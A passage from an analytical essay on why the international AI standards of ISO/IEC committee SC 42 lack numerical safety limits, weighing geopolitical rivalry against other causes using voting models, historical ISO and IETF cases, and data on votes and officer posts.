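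Both conditions matter. If the parties can link the agreement to something else, a reluctant country might accept a strict fishing quota in return for a trade concession. And if the others can go ahead without the reluctant country, its reluctance limits the agreement less. ISO's definition of consensus does not require unanimity, so Underdal's law applies to SC 42 only to the extent that the committee's leaders treat a particular country's opposition as decisive.

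In 1996 the American political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this definition, a standard can be strictly worded and have no depth. If SC 42 required language systems to answer 60 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly, and every system on the market already managed 90 per cent, the committee would have its first performance requirement but nobody would have to change anything. Whether a standard sets pass levels is therefore an imperfect measure of its strength.

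An agreement that includes everyone from the start tends to be shallow. A 1998 article by the same authors argues that states can get a deeper one if the most willing begin among themselves and admit others later, when the terms are already in place.

Fort proposes a similar approach for AI, in which like-minded countries would write the thresholds and possibly submit them to SC 42 afterwards. But SC 42's members could vote the text down, whereas a state that joins an existing treaty normally has to accept its terms. The early group may well persuade some of the other members by presenting a finished draft and some experience of using it.

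### A committee of seven

A small model shows how much the outcome depends on the voting rule. Seven national bodies must agree on how strict a standard should be, on a scale that starts at 0. Each body is named after its ideal level, so bodies 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 run from the most lenient to the strictest. If the vote fails, there is no standard, which counts as 0.

Each body dislikes a text more the further it is from its ideal. It votes for a text of strictness x if x is at least as close to its ideal i as 0 is:

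|x − i| ≤ i, or in other words 0 ≤ x ≤ 2i

So body 1 accepts anything up to 2, body 2 anything up to 4, body 4 anything up to 8, and so on. The table shows what happens under three possible rules.

| Strictness of the text | Bodies against | Share against | Unanimity | At most a quarter against | At least two-thirds in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | None | 0% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
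| Above 2, up to 4 | 1 | 14% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Above 4, up to 8 | 1 and 2 | 29% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Above 8, up to 10 | 1, 2 and 4 | 43% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Unanimity caps the text at 2, the quarter limit at 4 and the two-thirds rule at 8. A draft international standard has to meet both the quarter limit and the two-thirds rule, so the cap for this committee would be 4, a little below the 5 that the middle body wants.

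These are upper limits, and the text's actual strictness can depend as much on who writes the draft as on who votes. If body 5 wrote the draft, it would propose 4, the strictest text that can pass. If body 1 wrote it and could prevent amendments, the text would be at 1 under every rule.

So far the model has included no rivalries, and the countries' different preferences are enough to weaken the text on their own. If body 8, which favors strict standards, now votes against whatever body 9 has drafted, it casts the only negative vote allowed under the quarter limit. The draft must then satisfy body 1, and the cap drops from 4 to 2. Under the two-thirds rule alone, the cap would drop from 8 to 4, and under unanimity there would be no standard at all. A country that cares a good deal about safety can therefore weaken a standard by voting against a rival's draft, because doing so gives the most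 lenient country a veto.

If the drafters merely expect body 8 to behave like this, they will write the same draft at 2, and all seven bodies may vote for it, leaving no opposition on record. A unanimous vote for a mild standard can therefore occur whether everyone wanted a mild one or the drafters gave up on a stricter one at the start.

The model leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions could reverse its results.

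The cap of 4 assumes that every body votes. If body 2 abstains, only six votes count, and a text at 8 passes with five in favour and one against, which doubles the cap. If body 9 abstains instead, the cap stays at 4. Abstentions matter in practice because, according to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, countries in the Global South often abstain as a result of taking less part in the work. The effect on a text depends on whether the abstaining countries are lenient or strict, which nobody seems to have measured.

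The model also treats strictness as a single dimension, but a real draft has dozens of clauses that countries can trade. Body 1 might accept demanding rules on red teaming if the others drop a rule on training data. Such trades can make a text stricter than Underdal's minimum, but they can also leave it with little substance if each country insists on removing the one clause that would bother its own companies.

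Every vote also has the same weight, as in the real ballots. But if the chair would never declare consensus over body 1's objection, because it represents a large country whose companies have to use the standard, the chair would hold the text to 2 whatever the formal rule.

The most doubtful assumption is that a failed vote leaves everyone at 0. If Europe already has a standard at 6, and any company that wants to sell there has to meet it, then everyone is in effect at 6 when the ISO vote fails. Bodies 6, 8 and 9 then vote against anything milder than 6, because they prefer the result of a failed vote. Bodies 1, 2, 4 and 5 vote against anything stricter. Only a text at 6 can pass under any of the three rules, including the unanimity rule, which held the same countries to 2 when failure meant 0. The same logic protects a strict standard from softening once a committee has adopted it.

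It is unclear how far European rules on AI have this effect. Roberts and Ziosi think it is an open question whether companies will use the European standards outside Europe. If companies do, the need for broad agreement might do little harm to safety content. If they do not, something closer to the original model applies.

### Internet standards

The best-known statistical evidence on conflict in standards committees concerns companies, not states. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) built a simple model of such a committee and tested it on data from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards used to run the internet. The IETF works by consensus and cannot force anyone to follow its standards. But its endorsement can be worth a great deal to the company whose technology it picks, so companies may fight for a long time before agreeing.

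The technology also became more complicated and more people took part, so the slowdown alone does not prove that there was more conflict. To test for conflict, Simcoe compared the task force's standards with the documents it publishes only for information, where companies have less to gain from winning an argument. Simcoe also used participants' e-mail addresses to estimate how commercial each working group was. If conflict over profits was causing delays, the standards should have slowed more than the informational documents, most of all in the commercial groups.

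Standards production slowed between 1993 and 2003. *Standard Setting Committees* links the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain, created by the rapid commercialisation of the internet.

Simcoe's finding supports one step in the argument about SC 42, that a consensus procedure works less well when participants have more at stake against each other. It does not show that the standards became weaker, because Simcoe measured how long they took, and a committee that argues for longer may produce a better text. But under ISO's 36-month limit, SC 42 might drop a clause over the kind of conflict that delayed the IETF by months.

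*Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon's technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes two kinds of incentive. With a network standard, such as a Wi-Fi protocol, every company gains if all use the same one, even if some gain more than others, so they have a strong reason to keep negotiating. With a pollution standard, each company would prefer the others to comply while it saves the cost, so somebody has to enforce it. A limit on dangerous behaviour by AI systems is closer to a pollution standard, and a country that dislikes it loses less by walking away. Conflict over safety is therefore more likely than conflict over protocols to end in a weak standard or none.

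### ISO 14001

ISO had a similar conflict while developing ISO 14001, its environmental management standard, between 1993 and 1996. Delegates argued over much the same content that the AI standards lack. The European Community's own scheme, EMAS, set up in 1993, required participating factories to publish an externally verified statement on their environmental performance. European delegates wanted the ISO standard to be close enough to EMAS for companies to use it within that scheme. The American delegation, in which industry was strong, opposed requirements to disclose information or achieve particular results. American companies feared, among other things, that opponents would use published findings against them in court.

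The American side won most of the argument. The 1996 standard requires a company to publish its environmental policy but not its emissions. The company only has to consider whether to communicate about its significant effects on the environment, and record its decision. It must commit to obeying the law, preventing pollution and improving continually, but the standard sets no level of performance it must reach. ISO stated in the introduction that two organisations with similar activities and different environmental performance could both conform.

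This is probably the best historical case for the view that international agreement costs content. One large participant objected to specific duties, those duties had existed in a regional scheme, and the international text came out without them. (Whether firms that adopted it polluted less is a separate matter.)

But the two sides in this dispute, the United States and western Europe, were allies. The way American companies face lawsuits explains their disagreement, without any need to assume deliberate blocking. The Europeans might also have failed to obtain performance limits without the Americans there. Even EMAS, Europe's own scheme, set no common emission limits, and ISO was modelling the new standard on its quality management standard, which set no performance limits for products.

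The European Union kept its stricter scheme, EMAS, and in 2001 added the requirements of ISO 14001 to it while retaining the requirement for a public statement. The ISO compromise therefore did not weaken the European requirements, although companies elsewhere never had to meet them.

### ISO 26000

ISO 26000, on social responsibility, covers labour conditions, human rights and the environment, on which countries differ at least as much as they do on AI. ISO published it in 2010 as guidance without requirements. The draft had only just passed. When the vote closed on 14 February 2010, 60 of ISO's members had voted in favour and 18 against:

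18 / 78 = 23.1 per cent against, with a limit of 25 per cent

If two of the 60 yes votes had been no, the share of votes against would have been 25.6 per cent and the draft would have failed. The P-members voted 56 to 15 in favour, or 79 per cent. As in the committee of seven, the quarter limit came much closer to stopping the text than the two-thirds rule did.

The draft may have passed only because it was guidance, but ISO had already chosen a guidance document, not intended for certification, when it approved the project in early 2005, five years before the vote. That choice could at most have been made in anticipation of the vote. The sponsors may have ruled out requirements because they expected countries or companies to reject them, or because they thought no auditor could sensibly certify a firm as socially responsible. One would need the discussions of 2004 to tell which.

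The working group revised the text after the draft vote, and in the final vote 93 per cent of the P-members that voted approved it. The five that voted against were Cuba, India, Luxembourg, Turkey and the United States.

The opponents included both the United States and Cuba, but neither China nor Russia, so they were not a geopolitical bloc. The great rivalries of the time would have been a poor predictor of the opposition.

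Both cases support the claim that differences between countries can keep demanding content out of an ISO text, or at least threaten it, but neither is evidence that the countries have to be strategic rivals. If ordinary differences in law and business interests are the main obstacle, the remaining members of SC 42 would still struggle to agree on pass levels without China.

### The present rivalry

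Rivalry over AI is much more explicit than it was over ISO 14001, so the older cases may understate the effect of rivalry. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs American officials to use their position in standard-setting bodies to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. It criticizes burdensome regulation in international forums and attempts by Chinese companies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published the same month, supports work through ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and calls for faster work on standards, including safety standards.

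According to *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, a report from the USSC, an Australian research centre, China is now the most active participant across ISO and IEC and has multiplied its leadership positions in their technical committees by between five and 17. American engagement has levelled off or declined.

This argument does not identify which country would want the milder text. Western discussions often assume it would be China, but on the public statements of 2025, the United States looks like the more probable opponent of a strict limit. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) of CnAISDA, a Chinese network of AI safety organisations, describes experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and want common international standards to reduce them. It lists the American administration's emphasis on opportunity over safety as an obstacle to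 working with them. However, these experts do not cast China's vote in SC 42, and a government can praise safety standards in general while opposing any particular one.

China may also care more about trade than about safety limits. The consultancy Oxford Analytica, in *Geopolitics of AI technical standards will heat up* (2024), judges that China's main aim is to create markets for its exports rather than to spread its political norms. If so, China would probably fight over patents, interfaces and surveillance products, and object little to a limit on, for example, how often a model gives instructions for making a weapon.

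The most visible recent dispute over AI standards was again between allies, the United States and Europe. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout*, reported that after the European bodies CEN and Cenelec abandoned their consensus process, ISO and IEC refused to develop two standards for the EU's AI Act in parallel with them. The United States and others opposed CEN leading the work. The dispute was more about procedure and control than about how strict the standards should be.

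### Rivalry as a spur

Rivalry might even make standards more demanding. A country whose companies already meet strict limits has a commercial reason to propose them, on top of any concern for safety, because its rivals' companies would have to spend money to comply.

Something similar may have happened with international food-safety standards. In a note to the Ada Lovelace Institute article, Pouget observes that richer countries led the writing of these standards because they had the resources to take part, and that poorer countries find the added cost harder to bear, particularly if they hope to export. The rules were stricter than the poorest country would have chosen, despite the broad membership. This is like the committee of seven if the strict bodies wrote the draft and some of the lenient ones were absent.

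Rivals can also share a fear. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks while they compete over nearly everything else. Hostile states can agree on hard numbers, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear missiles during the Cold War. But those negotiations covered a few things that each side could count and badly wanted limited. SC 42 writes mostly horizontal standards, which apply to chatbots and factory robots alike, and its members share no comparable fear that would push them to agree on an error rate for all of these systems. Rivals seem more likely to agree on a narrow standard, such as a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

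A country has a commercial reason to block a rival's strict proposal if it would burden the country's own companies, even if the country agrees about the danger. Whether the proposal survives then depends on how many other countries it can persuade to oppose the proposal.

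## The case that the process focus has other causes

SC 42 might have produced much the same standards even if all its members had been allies. It writes for every sector at once, in a field where measurement methods are still new. Companies supply many of the experts, ISO provides templates, and standards committees often leave choices about acceptable risk to legislators. Each of these factors could explain part of the focus on process, even if rivalry also contributed.

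### Rivals in the same working group

Experts from rival states seem to work together fairly well. Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, set out to explain a contrast. Technical experts from the United States and China readily collaborate on technical AI standards in transnational standards organisations, while governments are much less willing to collaborate on global ethical standards in international organisations. The explanation has three variables: the actors who make up the organisation, the issues it works on, and the "games" its members play when they try to set a standard. (Cihon's contrast between Wi-Fi protocols and pollution limits is one example of how such games can differ.)

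On this account, rivals should find it fairly easy to cooperate in SC 42, at least while a working group is drafting, because the group consists of technical experts who act in a personal capacity. Whether cooperation is as easy during balloting is less clear, because national bodies cast the votes and some of them are part of their country's government.

Von Ingersleben-Seip calls the empirical analysis preliminary. It also compares experts on technical issues with governments on ethical ones, so both the participants and the type of issue differ. A case of experts working on an ethical issue would help separate the two, and SC 42 offers a partial one. According to Roberts and Ziosi, its Technical Specification on unwanted bias, TS 12791, covers sources of bias, statistical metrics and methods of treatment. So a committee that includes rival states agreed on a text about an ethical issue,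 but the text concerns how to measure and reduce bias, not how much of it is acceptable.

The experts may be on good terms because they have learned to avoid subjects their governments would fight over. If so, their standards will also be mild.

*Small Yards, Big Tents*, a Brookings Institution report (Kerry, 2024), gives a similar account from people who take part in international standards bodies. They described Chinese participants as often constructive, and said China's attempts to game the system had achieved little because the process mostly weeded out weak proposals. This is good evidence that one state cannot push a bad text through, but much weaker evidence that it cannot keep a strict clause out, because blocking a clause requires only enough opposition and a plausible technical reason.

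### A remit that covers every use

SC 42 would struggle to set a single limit on serious errors that suits every AI system. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects one good applicant in 100 may well do better than a tired recruiter, but a surgical robot that cuts the wrong tissue in one operation in 100 would be unacceptable. If the limit were one in 100, the robot's manufacturer could advertise conformity with an international standard while injuring patients. If it were one in 100,000, probably no hiring tool could pass, and nobody could check, because employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

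ISO/IEC's rules for drafting standards (2021) state that exhaustive performance requirements are impractical for most complex items. The preferred alternative is for a standard to require the supplier to state performance data, in which case the standard must also specify how to measure them. SC 42 does something close to this when it standardises a method for testing classifiers and leaves the pass level to others.

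But the same rule adds that this approach "is not acceptable in the case of health and safety requirements". The rule therefore justifies omitting a limit much better for software that sorts holiday photos than for a surgical robot.

Someone who blames rivalry can also point out that a horizontal committee does not have to set one limit for everything. ISO/IEC describe a common way to divide a series of standards, in which Part 1 sets general requirements and later parts set particular ones for products such as electric irons, spin extractors and dishwashers. SC 42 could in principle put common tests in one part and limits for hiring tools, medical software and chatbots in others, with help from the committees for those sectors.

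SC 42's remit probably does not come from rivalry. JTC 1 had been writing IT standards that apply across domains for three decades before it created SC 42, so it was natural to give the AI committee a similarly broad remit. That remit explains well why there is no universal limit, but it explains much less well why SC 42 and its partner committees have not yet published limits for particular uses. The state of measurement is a better candidate explanation for the lack of those limits.

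### The state of measurement

A standard is supposed to contain only requirements that someone can verify. ISO/IEC prohibit phrases such as "sufficiently strong", which they consider subjective. They also prohibit a requirement on a product's reliability if no known test can verify it "in a reasonably short time". A committee might therefore leave out a limit on dangerous behaviour simply because it was following these rules.

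The time problem is severe for rare failures. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 300 flawless trials, and by the same calculation, showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes roughly 300,000.

Running 300,000 prompts through a chatbot is feasible, but the calculation is valid only if the tester draws the trials at random from the situations that will arise in use. Attackers search for a prompt that works and then share it, so their prompts are not a random sample. Performing 300,000 surgical operations as a test is not feasible, and the results of a simulation are only as reliable as its model of the patient.

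Roberts and Ziosi note that developers update language models frequently, and that bias can come from both the training data and the interaction with a user. A result for one version or one style of prompt may not hold for another. This is partly why they would leave detailed specifications to faster organisations.

Process standards age more slowly than specific test methods. Participants in a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* expected process-oriented standards to remain applicable as AI capabilities change, while specific evaluation methods would need updating. They still wanted test methods to be developed faster within ISO. A committee that has to spend three years on a text that should last for five more can sensibly require testing in that text and leave the test methods to a document that is easier to replace.

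Immature measurement is the most convincing explanation for the process focus in standards for language systems, but it is less convincing for older and narrower technology. Classifier testing is a comparatively mature subject, yet even the new edition of the standard on it appears to contain no limits.

SC 42 could also have put a provisional limit in a Technical Specification and revised it later, but it does not seem to have done so.

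Immature test methods also provide a good pretext for opposing limits. A national body that votes against a draft must give technical reasons, so a country that dislikes a limit for commercial or strategic reasons will naturally object that the test is not ready. Because the test often is not ready, the objection will look the same whatever the motive.

### Companies and certifiers

According to Kerry, stakeholders lead the drafting in most standards bodies. The American system is openly industry-led. In China, state agencies supervise the work but organise mainly companies to do it. Many of the people who write AI standards in both countries therefore work for firms that will have to apply them.

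A company has good reason to prefer process requirements to numerical limits. A numerical limit can make a product already on sale noncompliant, and a competitor may find the limit easier to meet. A duty to assess risks takes staff time but leaves the decision about the product with the company. This preference is not entirely self-serving, since a firm that knows its system well may choose better tests than a committee could.

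The public positions of business groups fit this account. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) praises 42001, 23894 and 42005 as "country/region agnostic" and warns that national or regional technical requirements increase compliance costs. It also acknowledges that standards often emerge from the needs of developers and deployers rather than those of regulators. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes an earlier industry victory in the EU's AI Act, which lets providers of most systems that need an assessment do it in-house. That victory concerned a law, so it only suggests what companies want from SC 42.

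Auditors and consultants also gain from management-system standards. ISO/IEC require a committee proposing such a standard to identify the affected parties, and give certification bodies, accreditation bodies and consultants among the examples. The committee must also consider the costs and benefits of third-party certification, and the standard should make it easy to audit several management systems together. A firm that already audits information security can thus offer to audit AI on the same visit. Matusow (2023), in slides for an ANSI event, describes JTC 1's AI standards as "Not standardized regulation" and as dependent on strong accreditation and certification.

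A committee may favor certification simply because it encourages companies to adopt a standard. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed reported low adoption of international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception. Companies usually need an outside incentive to adopt standards that reduce harm to others, and a certificate they can show customers provides one.

The auditors' interest does not by itself explain the missing limits, because laboratories would earn money from testing AI against limits, as they do from testing helmets. But a management-system auditor can start work as soon as the standard is published, while an AI laboratory first needs a test that people trust.

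Those who blame rivalry between states can accept nearly all of this, because companies' preferences reach the ballot through national bodies. If a Chinese benchmark would embarrass American developers, an American vote against it serves both commercial and national interests. The International Chamber of Commerce itself complains that some participants use standards projects to pursue policy or trade agendas. But the two explanations imply different alliances. If companies are the main cause, firms from rival states should often want the same flexible wording, and removing one of those states from the committee should change little.

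### AI standards and investment

Companies would have a motive to steer standards if some kinds helped them and others cost them money. Canayaz and Wang tried to measure this in *Crafting an AI Compass* (2024). They collected 5,456 standards that AI-related committees published between 1972 and 2023, sorted them by the words in their titles, and compared them with companies' spending from 2017 to 2022.

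A simple comparison of standards and investment would mislead, because strong companies may both influence standards and invest differently from weak ones. Canayaz and Wang therefore use changes in the membership of the United Nations Security Council, which they expect to alter the number of standards without directly affecting investment. Ten of the Council's 15 seats rotate, and earlier research had found that countries receive more American aid while they hold one. Canayaz and Wang assume that these countries also give more support to the permanent members in ISO committees. When more of a committee's members sit on the Council, an American, British or French secretariat should therefore be able to publish more standards. They use these changes to estimate how the standards affect investment by companies in the secretariat's country.

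The table shows the estimated change in annual spending, in percentage points of a company's assets, when the number of standards rises about 2.7-fold (one unit on a logarithmic scale).

| Standards | Capital spending | Research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | +1.58 | +5.17 |
| Data interchange | +0.30 | +1.00 |
| Privacy | Negative, not significant | −9.36 |
| Ethics and accountability | Negative, not significant | Negative, not significant |
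| From the committee for "Guidance on AI" (SC 42) | −0.78 | −1.91 |

The signs make sense because a company can learn from a machine learning standard which technique others will use, then stop waiting and invest. A privacy standard may reduce the data the company can work with.

The sizes of the effects are harder to believe, because the average company in the sample spent 5.31 per cent of its assets on research and development and so could not cut that spending by 9.36 percentage points. The results for data interchange also conflict, since standards with that subject in their titles go with higher spending while the committee responsible for data interchange goes with lower spending. The label "AI standards" is also broad, covering 1,771 standards from one committee on industrial data and others on programming languages or identity cards.

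Canayaz and Wang provide a possible motive for lobbying, but they do not observe any company's lobbying, any drafts or any votes on clauses. Their categories also do not separate process duties from performance limits, so the privacy result cannot show that companies prefer one to the other. The result for SC 42 counts slightly against the view that industry shaped the committee's output to suit itself, because companies appear to have invested less after the committee published.

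The study also gives some support to the political explanation. Its method works only if political alignment between countries affects what ISO committees publish, and the authors found no comparable effect on investment when they repeated the analysis for secretariats in countries without a permanent Council seat, such as Germany and Japan. They infer that secretariat countries promote standards that favour their own companies. But these findings concern the number of standards, and a politically aligned committee could publish many without weakening any of them.

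### Templates

ISO bans performance levels in management-system standards, which is enough to explain why ISO/IEC 42001 has no limit. The 2023 ISO/IEC rulebook for JTC 1 contains the same exclusion. A proposer must say in the justification study whether the planned scope includes test methods or performance levels. ISO's Technical Management Board, which oversees the technical work, must approve the study before countries vote on the project. The standard should also suit organisations of every size and in all relevant sectors and cultures, which tends to make its language general.

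ISO 31000 had a similar influence on 23894, which takes its structure from that guide.

This explains these two documents very well but not the whole catalogue, because the general drafting rules favour performance requirements over process requirements. "Whenever possible," ISO/IEC tell drafters, "requirements shall be expressed in terms of performance". In their example, a standard for a table should require it to pass tests of stability and strength instead of requiring four wooden legs. Standards should usually omit requirements on the manufacturing process and require tests of the finished product instead. The rules allow exceptions, for instance where testing would be long and costly or where the process itself needs inspection, as with pressure vessels. SC 42 could perhaps claim both exceptions for AI, but its focus on process would still depart from the general rule.

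The template also applies only after somebody has chosen to write a management-system standard. The members of SC 42 approved that project by vote and could have prioritized something else. The study that precedes the vote must list any bodies known to oppose the proposal, so it might record a country's preference for another type of document.

An ISO/IEC drafting rule also lends some support to the rivalry explanation. ISO/IEC allow drafters to choose only characteristics "suitable for international acceptance", and suggest offering several options where laws or social conditions differ. An expert who drops a limit because a large country would reject it is therefore following the rules, and anticipating opposition is a normal part of the job. However, the rule applies to plugs and pipes as much as to AI, whether or not the countries involved are rivals.

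### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Engineers can measure how many cases of pneumonia an X-ray tool misses, but they have no special authority to decide how many missed cases are acceptable in return for a faster diagnosis. That choice sets the interests of some patients against those of others, and in a democracy one would expect elected legislators, or a regulator who answers to them, to make it.

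People in the standards world often say that standards should supply methods and governments should set limits. The International Chamber of Commerce argues that standards can be used to explain how to comply with a regulation but cannot extend it or replace governments. ISO and IEC prohibit legal or statutory requirements in their documents, though a committee can still choose a numerical limit. On this view, a cautious country and a permissive one can use the same SC 42 method and each set its own limit.

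In practice, legislators often hand the question back to the committee, and no limit is set if each waits for the other. Corporate Europe Observatory criticises the EU's AI Act for leaving the practical meaning of terms such as "risk management" and "transparency" to standard-setters. *European standardization in flux* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for the EU, which has strong incentives to delegate detailed technical rules but wants to keep control of them because they are politically charged.

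Standards bodies also do not always defer. They set impact limits for helmets and failure rates for industrial safety functions, and both involve a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. Perhaps these judgements are easier because people have lived with helmets and machines for decades and broadly agree about them. If so, the obstacle for AI standards is a lack of agreement, which is also the obstacle in the rivalry explanation.

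The two can still lead to different outcomes. A committee that defers on principle would leave out the limit even if all its members wanted the same one, whereas a committee divided by rivalry would include it once the rivals left, if the remaining members agreed.

### What each explanation predicts

Several of these causes could affect the same clause, so no single vote or comment will show which ones did. Standards from committees without rivals are probably the most useful evidence, because the absence of rivals is a reason to expect limits in those standards only if the rivalry explanation is right. Votes are less useful, since drafters who anticipate opposition can write a mild text that passes unanimously.

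| Explanation | Votes | Comments on drafts | Document types | Standards made without rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | Blocs oppose each other's strict drafts, or all approve a mild one | Rivals ask to delete or soften limits, especially in each other's proposals | Strict projects end as weaker documents or never begin | Limits appear |
| Horizontal remit | Countries of all kinds oppose a universal limit | Members name sectors that the limit would not fit | General texts from SC 42, limits from sector committees | Horizontal standards still lack limits, sector standards may have them |
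| Immature measurement | No blocs, and support grows as tests improve | Members question whether a test is valid or repeatable | Reports first, then provisional specifications, then full standards | Limits are missing or provisional |
| Companies and certifiers | Countries with large AI industries vote alike, even if they are rivals | Members from several countries object to cost and ask for flexibility | Certifiable management standards come early | Process text persists wherever companies do most of the drafting |
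| Templates | Little opposition from anyone | Members and ISO editors cite the drafting rules | Process text in management-system standards, limits possible elsewhere | The same template yields the same process text |
| Deference to legislators | Countries oppose any limit, whether strict or lenient | Members call the level a matter for national law | Test methods that leave the level to a regulator | Limits appear only where a legislator has set the level or asked the committee to |

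## Whether rival states can block a standard, and how they have voted

The most obvious way rival states could weaken SC 42's standards is to vote drafts down, but no country can do this alone, and even a group of close allies would struggle to.

### How many votes it takes

If all 49 P-members vote on a draft International Standard and no other country does, 13 negative votes (26.5 per cent) are needed to exceed the one-quarter limit, since 12 are only 24.5 per cent. Denying the draft a two-thirds majority takes 17 negative votes.

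| Who votes | Votes counted | Negatives that fail the quarter test | Negatives that fail the two-thirds test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 P-members, the total in December 2020 | 31 | 8 | 11 |
| 49 P-members | 49 | 13 | 17 |
| 49 P-members, 11 of which abstain | 38 | 10 | 13 |
| 49 P-members and 20 other countries, all 20 in favour | 69 | 18 | 17 |

The smallest group that can block a draft has grown from eight countries in 2020, when ISO counted 31 P-members, to 13. Abstentions reduce the number needed. Votes from outside the committee can help a draft pass the quarter test but not the two-thirds test, so in the last row 17 P-members are enough to block it however outsiders vote.

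Opponents with enough votes to block an International Standard may only manage to downgrade it to a Technical Specification, which has to pass only the two-thirds test. For example, a draft with between 13 and 16 negative votes out of 49 would fail as an International Standard but could pass as a Technical Specification.

Any count of blocs involves some guesswork about which countries would vote together. A reasonable guess for the American side is the ten countries in Fort's "like-minded" group, the signatories of the Seoul declaration: the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy. If all ten voted no, they would be three votes short of blocking a standard. Without the four European countries, they would be seven short.

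China would find it even harder. It belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that had at most 11 members in 2025. Even if every member sat on SC 42 and voted with China, the group could not reach 13 votes, and India, for one, would often have no reason to vote with China.

The European national bodies could probably block a draft by themselves. Ten of them appear in SC 42's plenary records for 2024 as objecting, abstaining, or supplying an officer or editor: Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Finland, the Netherlands and Spain have also been members, which brings the total to 13. But they would all have to agree, and no more than two European bodies objected to the same resolution at either 2024 plenary.

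These counts assume full turnout, which is unrealistic. In two SC 42 ballots from 2024, 40 countries took part and 11 abstained. That left 29 votes that counted, and at that number eight negative votes would block an International Standard. The six signatories from outside Europe could block one with Britain and Germany. In theory, China could also do so with seven BRICS partners.

A draft would be most likely to fail if both the United States and China opposed it, because the ten signatories need only three more votes to block it and China could probably find them. Both countries might oppose a strict numerical limit, since each has large AI companies with products to protect. The voting rules therefore protect a draft more against disagreement between the two countries than against their shared interest in a mild text.

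### Influence before the ballot

One persistent expert in a working group can change a standard much more than one negative vote in 49 can. If an expert raises the same objection to a clause at every meeting, softening the clause is often the easiest way for the others to finish on time, and it removes the expert's country's reason to vote against the standard.

Working Group 3, the trustworthiness group of SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 23894 and most of the committee's other documents on safety. The *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) records 41 teleconferences in the six months before the October 2024 plenary, or nearly two a week. A country with a few full-time standards experts can attend them all, but one that relies on volunteers probably cannot.

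At the start of that plenary week, the group planned to recommend ballots on five new projects. By the end it was recommending two, on assessing reliability and on documenting ethical implications. It held back the other three, on watermarking, the governance of human oversight, and extending its robustness methods to more kinds of AI, marking them "needs more work". No national body voted on these decisions. The remark may well be accurate, but it could also be a polite way to record that someone influential was unhappy. Filip does not attribute the decisions to any country.

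A project can also stop because too few experts contribute. The group cancelled two meetings on ISO/IEC 24029-3, its standard on testing the robustness of neural networks, because nobody had sent in contributions. This counts somewhat against the rivalry explanation, since the standard is one of SC 42's few documents on testing, and a shortage of experts rather than a hostile state held it up.

Filip also lists what the group had yet to cover, including "Safety (in general)", and says a key issue is the need for standards with verifiable requirements that can support regulation. The people in charge of the work thus saw much the same gap that outsiders complain about. Filip describes the gap as work still to do and does not suggest that anyone had opposed doing it.

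Another opportunity comes when a group works through the national comments on a draft. The meeting can accept, reject or rewrite each comment, and an absent country depends on others to defend its position. In April 2024 SC 42 tried to limit this disadvantage. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) requires that national bodies have at least four weeks to respond to any matter that needs their answer but was not considered at the meeting. The rule gives them time to consult at home, which should particularly help small delegations, though they still have to notice that a clause has changed.

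### Who holds the posts

Chairs, convenors and editors make many small decisions that nobody reviews. An editor has some of the power that the drafting body had in the committee of seven, because amending an existing sentence is easier than getting a new one added.

The table combines the officer list that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 published in September 2025 with the editors it re-appointed in October 2024. It leaves out the co-convenors that partner committees chose for the joint groups, and editors SC 42 appointed later.

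| Country | Chair and committee manager | Convenors | Editor posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Both | 1 | 2 |
| Ireland | | 3 | 0 |
| Japan | | 2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | | 1 | 4 |
| China | | 1 | 2 |
| France | | 1 | 1 |
| Italy | | 1 | 0 |
| Switzerland | | 1 | 0 |
| Germany | | 0 | 4 |
| Korea | | 0 | 3 |
| Canada | | 0 | 2 |
| India | | 0 | 2 |
| Australia, Austria, Sweden | | 0 | 1 each |

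The United States holds the two most important posts in SC 42. Wael Diab has chaired the committee since it began and will stay until the end of 2027, according to ISO, and ANSI runs the secretariat. If China objected persistently to a clause, an American chair would judge whether this amounted to sustained opposition. An ANSI nominee, Laura Lindsay, will chair the parent committee, JTC 1, from 2027 to 2029, according to the Japanese Standards Association's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

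Below that level, Europeans hold seven of the 11 convenorships, and three of those belong to Ireland, which is not an AI superpower. The group that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 had a Canadian convenor, Paul Cotton, from its start until the end of 2024, and ISO/IEC 23894 had a German editor, Peter Deussen. If officers softened either standard, they were probably not acting for the United States or China.

China convenes Working Group 5, which covers computational approaches. A Chinese editor, Xiaoqi Cao, was also in charge of TS 8200, one of the committee's more safety-relevant documents, which covers keeping automated AI systems controllable. This is evidence against the idea that China avoids safety work or that other countries exclude China from it.

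### What China means by leading

On 24 November 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced a much larger role for China in developing international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) puts the total at 78, of which 29 are foundational and 49 are for particular sectors.

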